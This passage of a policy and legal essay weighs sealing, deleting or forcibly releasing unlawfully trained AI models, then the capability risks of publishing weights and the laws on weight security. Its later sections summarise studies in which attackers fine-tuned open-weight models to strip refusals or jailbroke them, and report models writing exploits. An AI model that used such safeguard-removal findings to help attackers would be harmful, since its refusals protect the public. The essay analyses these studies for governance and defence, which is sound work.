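| Can investigators rerun the incident? | No | Yes, under supervision | Yes, if the company cooperates |
| What would a thief need? | A copy the company missed | The drives and two shares of the key | Access to the company's systems |
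| Can a court reverse a mistake? | No | Yes | Yes |

The seal should also cover the logs, the test environment and the software that ran the agents, since no one could reproduce the incident from the weights alone. The order should specify who may request access, for what purpose, and on what kind of isolated machine.

Sealed storage leaves one more copy in existence than deletion does, but that copy adds less risk than it seems to. Under either order, the company may have missed or hidden another copy, and no audit can rule that out. If the chance of such a copy is 5%, and the chance that someone steals the sealed drives and two key shares is 0.1% a year, five years of storage raise the chance that a copy exists outside the custodian's control from 5% to about 5.5%. The 0.1% is an assumption and would be far too low for a careless custodian.

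Choosing a custodian is harder than the engineering. A government agency has guards and vaults, but if the model is very good at hacking, an intelligence service might want to use it. A university or private escrow firm has less reason to misuse the model, but also less experience protecting something a foreign government might try to steal. Any of them would need clear legal protection against other agencies demanding the drives.

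Deletion is still better if the weights contain people's private photographs or records, because sealing the weights prolongs the intrusion and the victims may reasonably want them gone. It is also better if no custodian is trustworthy enough, or if nobody needs the model as evidence. For a model like the one in the Hugging Face attack, a judge could order it sealed at once and set a date for destroying it, perhaps a year after the last related case ends. Anyone who wanted to keep the model beyond that date would have to persuade the judge that there was still something to learn from it.

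## Proposals to force a model's release

Releasing a model would let the public use it, whereas sealing only preserves it. Alexander Hanff, a privacy technologist who helped develop the GDPR, proposed in a 2024 opinion article on the technology news site The Register that unlawfully trained language models be put in the public domain, instead of fining the companies or making them delete the models. Others have based arguments for openness on software licences or on promises by OpenAI's founders. Competition law is another possible ground, since it sometimes forces companies to share technology with rivals. No court or regulator appears to have ordered a company to publish a model's weights on any of these grounds.

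### Hanff's argument

Hanff's case has roughly five steps:

1. Companies trained large models on other people's data without the legal right to do so.
2. Weak laws and weak enforcement have let technology companies ignore people's rights for 25 years, so the penalty must be one that deters.
3. Deletion would be such a penalty, but it would waste the resources that went into training.
4. Publication would also take away what the company gained, without the waste.
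5. Regulators should therefore put these models in the public domain.

Courts disagree about the first step where the data is copyrighted text, as *Bartz* and *Ross* show. The third step has some support in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in AI, which calls deletion "an exceptionally harsh remedy" because it throws away all the computation used in training. But that computation has already been used whether or not the weights are kept, so deletion wastes something only if people would still have used the model, or if the company uses the same resources again to train a replacement. Both are likely for a current product and unlikely for a retired one.

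The company could also avoid wasting the model without publishing it, by continuing to use it and paying the people whose data it took. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* suggests a "head-start" injunction, which would bar the company from using the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. If licensing the data would have delayed the launch by nine months, the company would lose nine months of sales but keep the model.

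The fourth step is the weakest. A company that publishes a model still has its own copy, its customers and its servers. It loses only the advantage of being the sole seller, which would have lasted only until rivals matched the model. If that advantage earns a company an extra $200 million a month and rivals will catch up in three months, a publication order issued on launch day would cost the company about $600 million. An order issued at the end of a three-year lawsuit would cost it almost nothing. Companies sometimes give away models voluntarily, as Elon Musk's xAI did with the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024.

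"Public domain" is also a misleading name for the remedy. The term normally describes works that are not under copyright, and model weights may already be among them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, which requires a human author, though there is no settled precedent. Companies control their weights mainly by keeping them secret, so declaring a model public domain would change very little unless the company also had to hand over the weights.

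### Legal authority for a release order

American copyright law might help Hanff because it lets a court order the destruction or "other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. When Congress passed the law in 1976, a House committee explained that a court could have the articles sold, delivered to the plaintiff, or disposed of in some other way that would "avoid needless waste". Hanff's reasoning is similar, but the section was written for physical goods such as pirated records, whereas publishing a model creates any number of new copies. The plaintiff would also have to show that the section covers the model.

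The GDPR is even less suited to forcing a model's release. If a model contains personal data, publishing it discloses that data to everyone. If it contains none, the European Data Protection Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so a regulator would have no obvious power to order its release. In Europe, Hanff's remedy would probably need new legislation.

### The Free Software Foundation's demand

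In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for software that users may run, study, change and share, made a similar demand of Anthropic. The FSF holds the copyright in *Free as in Freedom*, a book about its founder Richard Stallman, and said that Anthropic's training data apparently included the book. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the FSF urged Anthropic to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code. The FSF said that if it joined a lawsuit like *Bartz* and found its licence violated, it "would certainly request user freedom as compensation".

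The Free Software Foundation (FSF) said what it would ask for in a lawsuit it had not joined, although Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* presents this as a demand. If the book is on the *Bartz* settlement's list and the FSF did not opt out, the FSF has since given up its claims over past training. Its list of requests also has a serious problem, because Anthropic's "complete training inputs" include other authors' books, which the company has no right to hand out.

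### The share-alike licence theory

The FSF's book has a licence that lets anyone use it, but derivative works must be free in the same sense. Licences of this kind are called share-alike or copyleft. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel. The GPL lets people copy and change a program, but if they distribute their version, they must offer its source code on the same terms.

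Some programmers argue that a model trained on GPL code must be released under the GPL too. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) says only that this "arguably" follows from a strong copyleft licence. A programmer who wanted a court to order a closed model's release would have to win on several points.

If training on the code is fair use, the developer didn't need a licence to do it, so the GPL's conditions don't apply under copyright law. The programmer would have to argue that the GPL is also a contract and that the developer accepted it.

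*Whether the model is based on the code.* The programmer's best example is a toy model described in *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on an open-source discussion forum. The model, which has 5 million weights, memorises the source code of Linux 1.0 (released in 1994) and prints it out, so it is little more than Linux in an unusual file format. Its creator put the training pipeline under the MIT licence, which has no share-alike condition, to show what a draft definition of open-source AI would permit.

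A commercial model that learned from millions of projects and memorised parts of a few is much harder to classify. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights may contain a copy of some training examples and a derivative work of others, depending on how heavily training compressed each one. In Germany, the *GEMA* ruling would help the programmer with any code the model can reproduce. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the court did not need to know in detail how memorisation works.

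Terms.law's *Training on open source code* (2025) notes that most open-source licences impose duties on distribution, whereas training mostly happens inside a company. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access has arguably distributed nothing. The theory therefore works better against developers who already publish their weights than against the closed models its supporters most want opened. The stricter AGPL licence also covers software used over a network, but far less code carries it.

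A company that breaks the GPL loses its permission to use the code, and the owner can sue for infringement. The result is usually damages or an order to stop using the code, rather than release of the company's own code. In 2024, for example, a Paris appeals court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay damages for breaching the GPL. Some companies have published their own code to settle such disputes, but they can normally remove the GPL code instead. A developer can't easily remove GPL code from a trained model, so it would have to withdraw the model, retrain it or release it.

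One lawsuit seeks to force the release of ordinary software. In 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, sued the television maker Vizio in California for the source code of GPL-licensed programs in its TVs. It argued that the GPL is a contract that buyers can enforce, and in 2023 a judge refused to throw the claim out. Even a complete win would concern code that Vizio installed in a product it sold, which is a much simpler case than a model trained on code.

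The largest American case about AI and open-source code hasn't tested the theory either. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that the code-writing tools Copilot and Codex reproduced their work without attribution. The first major appellate ruling about such tools came in this case on September 16, 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*). The appeal concerned a law against removing copyright information from works. Miller (2026) wrote for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the tools remove nothing from an existing copy, because they create new works that never contained the information. The judges declined to consider a second argument, about copying during training, because the programmers had forfeited it. The appeal covered only part of the case and did not decide whether a model inherits the licence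 of its training data.

In late 2025, Terms.law wrote that it was not settled law that models trained on GPL code are automatically GPL. Some supporters would write this requirement into new licences. An abstract on the site Private Law Theory describes a Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which would expressly extend share-alike conditions from training data to the resulting model. This would make the programmer's intent clear, but it would apply only to code released under the new licence, and fair use could still defeat it.

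### *Musk v. OpenAI*

A duty to release could also come from a promise. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued the company in February 2024 for abandoning what he called its Founding Agreement. He alleged that OpenAI had promised to be open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations".

Elon Musk's *Complaint* (2024) sought, among other things, an order that OpenAI keep "making AI research and technology developed at OpenAI available to the public". Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* describes this as a demand to open all of the company's research and technology, but the request does not mention model weights. OpenAI could have argued that a chatbot anyone may use is already "available to the public", and a judge would have had to decide what OpenAI must publish and when safety justified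 withholding it.

The promise was also loose. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, attached to the complaint, says that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In March 2024 OpenAI published a 2016 email exchange in which its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk replied, "Yup."

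Musk dropped this suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court that August. By the trial, he was seeking $150 billion over OpenAI's shift from its original nonprofit mission, and publication of its models seems to have played little part. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether a court could enforce such a promise by making a company publish a model.

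### Competition-law orders to share

Competition law provides the closest precedents, because authorities have made dominant companies share technology with rivals. In 2004 the European Commission gave Microsoft 120 days to disclose the information that competing server software needed to work with Windows, though not the Windows source code. Such an order is easy to undermine if it doesn't set a price. In 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft another €899 million, later cut to €860 million, for charging rivals too much for the information.

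In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, ordered the company to share parts of its search index and some data about users' searches. It must share them only with "qualified competitors", which have to meet data security standards and must not pose a risk to national security. Google has appealed.

An older American settlement, from 1956, went further by requiring AT&T to license all its existing patents to American companies free of charge. Economists led by Martin Watzinger later found that inventions building on those patents rose by 17% over the next five years. The increase came from outside the telephone equipment industry, which AT&T still controlled. The result supports Hanff's expectation that the public would find uses for an opened technology. It also suggests that publishing a model might do little for competition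 in chatbots if the developer still has most of the users and servers.

Each of these orders is far more limited than publishing a secret on the internet. AT&T's patents were already public, and the other two orders cover only the information competitors need. Courts are also wary of going further. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court warned that forced sharing can reduce companies' incentive to invest and leaves judges to set prices and terms. To promote competition, a court could instead make a developer sell rivals hosted access to its model at a regulated price. The court could later change or end that order, but it could not undo a public release of the weights.

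### Objections to forced release

Forced release can spread the data that made the training unlawful. If a company trained a model on private medical records and the model memorised some of them, publishing the weights repeats the original wrong on a larger scale. Anyone with the weights can keep trying to extract the records, with no filter to block their attempts.

A supporter could reply that courts should release only models that pass an extraction test, which would help with a model that learned general skills from many sources. But further training can bring out passages that a model refused to reproduce during testing, so passing the test is weak evidence that the model won't reproduce them after publication. This restriction would also exclude most of the FTC's deletion cases, which involved faces, children's data and home videos.

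**Release gives the victims nothing directly.** A novelist whose book was pirated would get no money, and anyone could use the model to write competing novels without paying for access. Hanff's supporters can answer that a fine paid to the government doesn't compensate the novelist either, and that a court could order damages as well as release. Release might compensate some victims. A programmer who put code under the GPL wanted others to share what they built with it, and the Free Software Foundation has said it would rather have freedom for users than money. A court could reasonably give more weight to release if the victims asked for it, but the owners of nearly half a million books are unlikely to agree.

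**Release destroys a trade secret.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. If the government had to pay a company billions of dollars for publishing its model, release would do little to punish the company. The best reply is that the government does not have to pay for property that someone forfeits for breaking the law. But the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and the Supreme Court has applied that limit to punitive forfeitures. A company could argue that losing a $10 billion secret over a small share of its training data is grossly out of proportion to the offence. This is a version of the "no bad bytes" objection. The company might also claim that an order to publish is compelled speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech,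 but the status of model weights is unsettled.

**Release rewards competitors.** According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's lawyers made this objection to Musk's first suit, telling the court that he wanted the fruits of OpenAI's work so that xAI could catch up. Supporters can reply that the loss to competitors is what makes the remedy a deterrent, but release would also hurt competitors who obeyed the law. A developer that spent $100 million licensing its data would have to compete with a free model built on data that someone else took. Deletion would protect that developer. This objection is the hardest to answer because it applies even if the model contains no private data and the company deserves to lose the model.

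Forced release might mainly benefit large cloud companies. Most people would use the published model through a business that can afford the servers to run it, though competition between those businesses should lower the price. Release would also give the public access to any dangerous abilities the model has.

### What a release order must specify

An order to "release the model" would be even vaguer than one to delete it, because developers disagree about what an open model includes. The Open Source AI Definition requires the complete source code, the weights, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains. A judge would have to settle at least these points:

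| Item | What the order must settle | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version, its numerical precision and any fine-tuning | The company publishes an early checkpoint or a heavily compressed copy |
| Code | The software and settings for running the model, and perhaps for training it | Nobody outside can run the files properly |
| Data | A description of the sources, or the data itself where sharing is lawful | The company publishes the material it took |
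| Licence | Permission to use, change and share the model, including under the company's patents | The company sues people who use it |
| Hosting | Where the files stay available, for how long, and who pays | The download disappears after a week |
| Date | When the company must publish, and what happens during an appeal | A higher court reverses the order too late |

How much a release order should cover depends on its purpose. The weights and the software for running them are enough to let people use the model, but outsiders need much more to check how the company trained it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* points out that with only the weights, nobody can confirm that the disclosed training procedure produced them. Even with every component, someone who repeats the training may not get identical weights.

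Where the training data is the problem, the order should require a description of the data and forbid its publication. This would not satisfy some developers of Debian, a version of Linux, who think most models meeting the Open Source AI Definition would still fail Debian's own rules because nobody may redistribute the models' training data.

A judge might want the licence to ban harmful uses, but copyleft licences such as the GPL don't allow extra restrictions on later versions. If weights have no copyright, a ban would rest on contract alone, and someone who got the files from a third party may never have agreed to the contract. The company also cannot license the passages of other people's books that the model memorised, so a user who prints out one of those passages could still be infringing copyright, even if a court ordered the release.

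A judge could require the company to keep the download online for a year. By then, other sites would probably have copies. The judge could also require the company to run the model for the public, which would help people without suitable hardware, but this would be a continuing expense, and someone would have to set limits on use.

Compliance with a release order would be much easier to check than compliance with a deletion order. An expert could compare the published file's hash with the hash of the file on the company's servers, then give both models the same prompts under the same settings. If the answers differed, the company would have to explain why. The judge should delay publication until every appeal is over.

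## What forced release does to the spread of dangerous capabilities

Delaying a release until the appeals are over also makes it less dangerous, because a model that was exceptional when the lawsuit began may be ordinary by the time the company has to publish it. The danger depends mostly on which models people can already download by then, and on whether any safeguards built into the weights still work once other people have the weights.

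### What the developer can no longer do

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities.

The developer can still publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights, mainly refusals of harmful requests. In some current open-weight models these are weak from the start. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. (Dual-use knowledge is useful for both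 peaceful research and weapons.)

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic published the research and competes with Z.ai, but government testers have reported similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. AISI said safeguards hardly impeded its tests, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model would help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

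### Training the safeguards away

Stronger refusals would not help much, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested what an attacker could achieve this way. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, after which it refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

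The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts. The altered version was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three.

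The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. It scored below o3 on professional-level challenges, and neither model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the altered model fell short of what the company calls High capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

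That reassuring result applies to one model from 2025. AISI has since tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model stalled at about step 11. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

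A court should still copy OpenAI's approach. If an expert tests only the model as the company would publish it, the results will partly reflect refusals that users can remove within days.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents that seemed to contain dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models performed much worse than the unfiltered one on the targeted topics and equally well on unrelated subjects.

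The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, using 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. An attacker has to supply the knowledge rather than recover it, because the model never learned it.

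This is the most encouraging result on tamper resistance, but it has limits. The 300 million tokens were about one part in 1,800 of the original training text, so an attacker with the budget OpenAI imagined could train on much more. The models were also very small by current standards. The test used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and even the unfiltered model got only about half of them right, compared with a quarter for guessing.

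Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that an additional safeguard helped with this, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. A model that reads scientific papers well may therefore learn from them some of what was filtered out of its training data.

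Removing only some of the data may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss. Its biology scores were no lower than expected from a comparison with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because so much of it is ordinary programming. In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the leading American models at coding. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-powered attacks. Removing the data may well have helped, but OpenAI's experiment gives a reason for doubt. If a model fails at hacking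 mainly because it is a poor agent, making it a better agent will also make it better at hacking, whatever data the developer removes.

A court cannot add a data filter to a finished model. The nearest substitute is machine unlearning, which further training can partly undo.

### Marginal risk

Even a model with no working safeguards may change little if people can already download another one like it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools:

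marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

OpenAI used this comparison, which it called "differential harm", when deciding whether to publish gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3. In outside biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological help available from open models.

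How much danger a release appears to add depends on what the tester counts as already available. For biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, which represented the most that an attacker might get out of the public version. If the public version's safeguards kept attackers from getting that much, the comparison made gpt-oss look safer than it was. But OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the same hostile training it gave gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was.

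A court should also ask how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. Suppose five developers each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills. Each can truthfully say that its release adds only three points, but together they add 15, which may be enough to take novices from failure to success. Wallace and colleagues warn against this gradual escalation. A release order could contribute to it, because the next developer could cite the court-released model as proof that its own adds nothing new.

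### How much sooner outsiders get the model

A court can roughly estimate the marginal risk of a forced release by asking how long outsiders would otherwise have had to wait for an equally capable open-weight model. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day that a public closed model had matched its score. By this measure, the gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4 and about three months by early December, because it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

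The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Suppose open-weight models match the best closed models after L months, and a court makes a company publish a model's weights A months after the model first became public. If the model was among the best when it first became public, outsiders get its abilities roughly L − A months early. Once A exceeds L, an equally good open-weight model should already exist, so the release adds nothing by this measure.

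| Age of the model at release (A) | General ability (L = 3) | Hacking (L = 6.5) |
|---|---|---|
| New | 3 months early | 6.5 months early |
| 2 months | 1 month early | 4.5 months early |
| 6 months | No gain | Half a month early |
| 12 months | No gain | No gain |
| 36 months | No gain | No gain |

Lawsuits take years, so any model that was on sale when the New York Times sued OpenAI would now be far down the table. However, an order might also cover newer models that the company built from the old one, and the danger would then depend on the newest of them. If the company had launched that model a month before the forced release, outsiders would get its hacking capabilities about five and a half months early.

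A forced-release order hurts the company most when it also does the most to spread the model's abilities, which is a problem for supporters of the remedy. Waiting until a release is safe removes most of the penalty.

### What a few months are worth

Delaying a model's release by a few months can matter a lot if defenders use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and limited access to selected defenders under Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong skills. If a court had forced Anthropic to publish Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had those skills when the defenders were only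 starting to look for vulnerabilities.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have coped if Mythos had become public in April. He expected more attacks, but thought the release would have sped up an existing trend rather than changed the kind of risk people faced. His main evidence was that little had visibly gone wrong in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is "nervous about it".

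His evidence is weaker for April than for September, because defenders had had five months to prepare by then. But he is right that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploits, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

The same few months of early access could do more lasting harm in biology than in software, even if far fewer people were able to exploit them. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to develop and distribute.

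### Where the estimate fails

The size of the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. AISI put it at four to seven months for hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in overall ability between January and May 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as good overall as a closed model from December 2025 and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. By that assessment, open-weight models were further behind overall than in hacking, the opposite of what Raschka's and Barry's figures suggest.

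Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. If the gap is nine months, the forced release of an eight-month-old model could still spread new capabilities. But none of these estimates would make an ordinary general-purpose model look dangerous to release after three years.

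The formula also needs adjusting for a model that the company never released. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score with private models before any public model does, so a private model's lead over the public ones must be added to L. This applies to the experimental model in OpenAI's July 2026 test, whose age doesn't matter until a public closed model catches up with it.

Specialised models are a bigger problem because an overall score is a poor measure of them. Open-weight developers could take years to match a model trained on unpublished laboratory results, and might never do so if they couldn't get similar data. Courts are unusually likely to see such models because companies sometimes break the law to get data that nobody else has. A face recogniser trained on millions of private photographs might still outperform any downloadable alternative long after the company stopped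 selling it.

The estimate can fail even for an old general-purpose model if open-weight developers have deliberately left dangerous knowledge out of their models. Suppose a two-year-old closed model contains a lot of information about dangerous pathogens, while every open-weight model that beats it overall has had that material filtered out. The formula would give a gain of zero, even though the release would supply the information the other developers had withheld. A judge should therefore ask for a comparison on each dangerous ability rather than rely on a ranking of general intelligence.

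Finally, other developers could speed up their work by training the published model further or using its outputs to train their own models. If the published model was ahead of theirs, the whole open-weight field would advance sooner than the L − A formula suggests. An old model would make little difference, for the same reason that it would be of little use to an attacker.

### What the public gains

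A fair comparison has to count the benefits of open weights. AISI says that some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, requires access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study how removing data changes a model's internal workings. Many of the experiments that exposed weak unlearning methods also depended on models that researchers could download and retrain.

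Defenders benefit too, because they can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending confidential data to another company, and no developer can change or withdraw it while they rely on it. Users of Claude Fable 5 had no such protection when Anthropic withdrew it in June 2026. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used an open model while dealing with the July break-in.

Open-weight models are also often cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices make it easier for a small hospital to test its own network and for criminals to attack it.

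Publishing weights also makes power less concentrated. A few companies now decide who may use the most capable models and for what purposes, and governments can put pressure on those companies. Once thousands of people have copied a model, neither companies nor governments can easily take it away. This is perhaps the best argument for open weights in general, but it is a weaker argument for a court ordering the release of one particular model, because if that model is old enough to be safe, people can probably download a better one already.

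The benefits of release, like the risks, depend on what the model adds to those already available. An attacker or a hospital gains little from a model that is worse than one they already have. Research is an exception, because historians of AI, or experts investigating why a widely used model gave harmful advice, need that particular model and not a newer one of similar ability. An old closed model can be valuable to researchers long after it has stopped being useful to attackers, though researchers may not need a public release if the company gives them controlled access.

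### Releases that nobody prepared for

OpenAI decided what went into gpt-oss knowing that it might publish the weights. It reduced the biology data, trained the model to refuse harmful requests, tested it with attacks, and had its safety advisers review the results. It could have cancelled the release if the results had been bad. Moonshot likewise cut the hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing. A developer that plans a release can take such precautions, although not every developer does, as GLM-5.3 shows.

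A company that never meant to publish a model may have kept dangerous biology in the training data because it is useful to vaccine researchers, and relied on classifiers to keep that knowledge from everyone else. An order to release the weights would not include those classifiers. Publishing the weights behind Claude Fable 5, for example, would have given everyone something close to Claude Mythos 5, the version Anthropic reserved for approved defenders.

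A judge could require the company to test the model the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it. But OpenAI had a reason to hope for low scores because it wanted to release its model, while a company fighting a release order could exaggerate the danger to keep its model secret. The judge would do better to appoint an independent expert, who would need the weights, good training software and possibly more than a million dollars' worth of computing time. The expert should compare the model with the open-weight models available at the time of release, since a comparison made a year earlier would be out of date.

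If the model failed the test, the judge would have few ways to make the release order safe. The company could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users could undo that training. The company could also train a new model on filtered data and release that instead, which might satisfy a plaintiff who mainly wanted the public to have something useful. But that would take another full training run, and the company would still have the original model to itself.

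## Keeping weights secure under a deletion or release order

A developer that has to delete or publish a model usually has separate legal duties to keep its weights secure. These duties matter most while the case is going on, because lawyers, experts, auditors and custodians may ask for access to files that only a few engineers could reach before.

### Laws on weight security

Since August 2, 2025, Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models already on the market by August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*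 (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026.

The Act does not define "adequate", but the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice*, published on July 10, 2025, gives details. Signing it is voluntary, and developers that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. Signatories decide which attackers they need to stop and choose protections to match. For unpublished weights, the code lists an internal registry of every device and location that stores them, encryption in storage and transit, and alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. A company that keeps such a registry already has most of the list of copies that a deletion order would require.

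California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. Because the threshold measures computation, a very capable model can fall outside the law if its developer trained it efficiently. The law requires these developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It sets no minimum level of security, but a developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

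New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended on March 27, 2026, will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's wording on weights and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services, an experienced cybersecurity regulator, will have broad power to write rules under the act. Those rules could be more specific than the statute.

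Both state laws require a developer to report the theft of its weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. Signatories to the EU code, by contrast, must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. A court that wants to learn of a theft before it causes harm should therefore include a reporting duty in its order.

Developers have also made their own commitments in safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that were current in November 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but SB 53 now makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework. Their commitments differ. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 policy aimed to stop criminal gangs from stealing its most capable models, but did not aim to stop a government that specifically targeted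 the company.

### RAND's five security levels

Whether security is adequate depends on which attacker it has to stop. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
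| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

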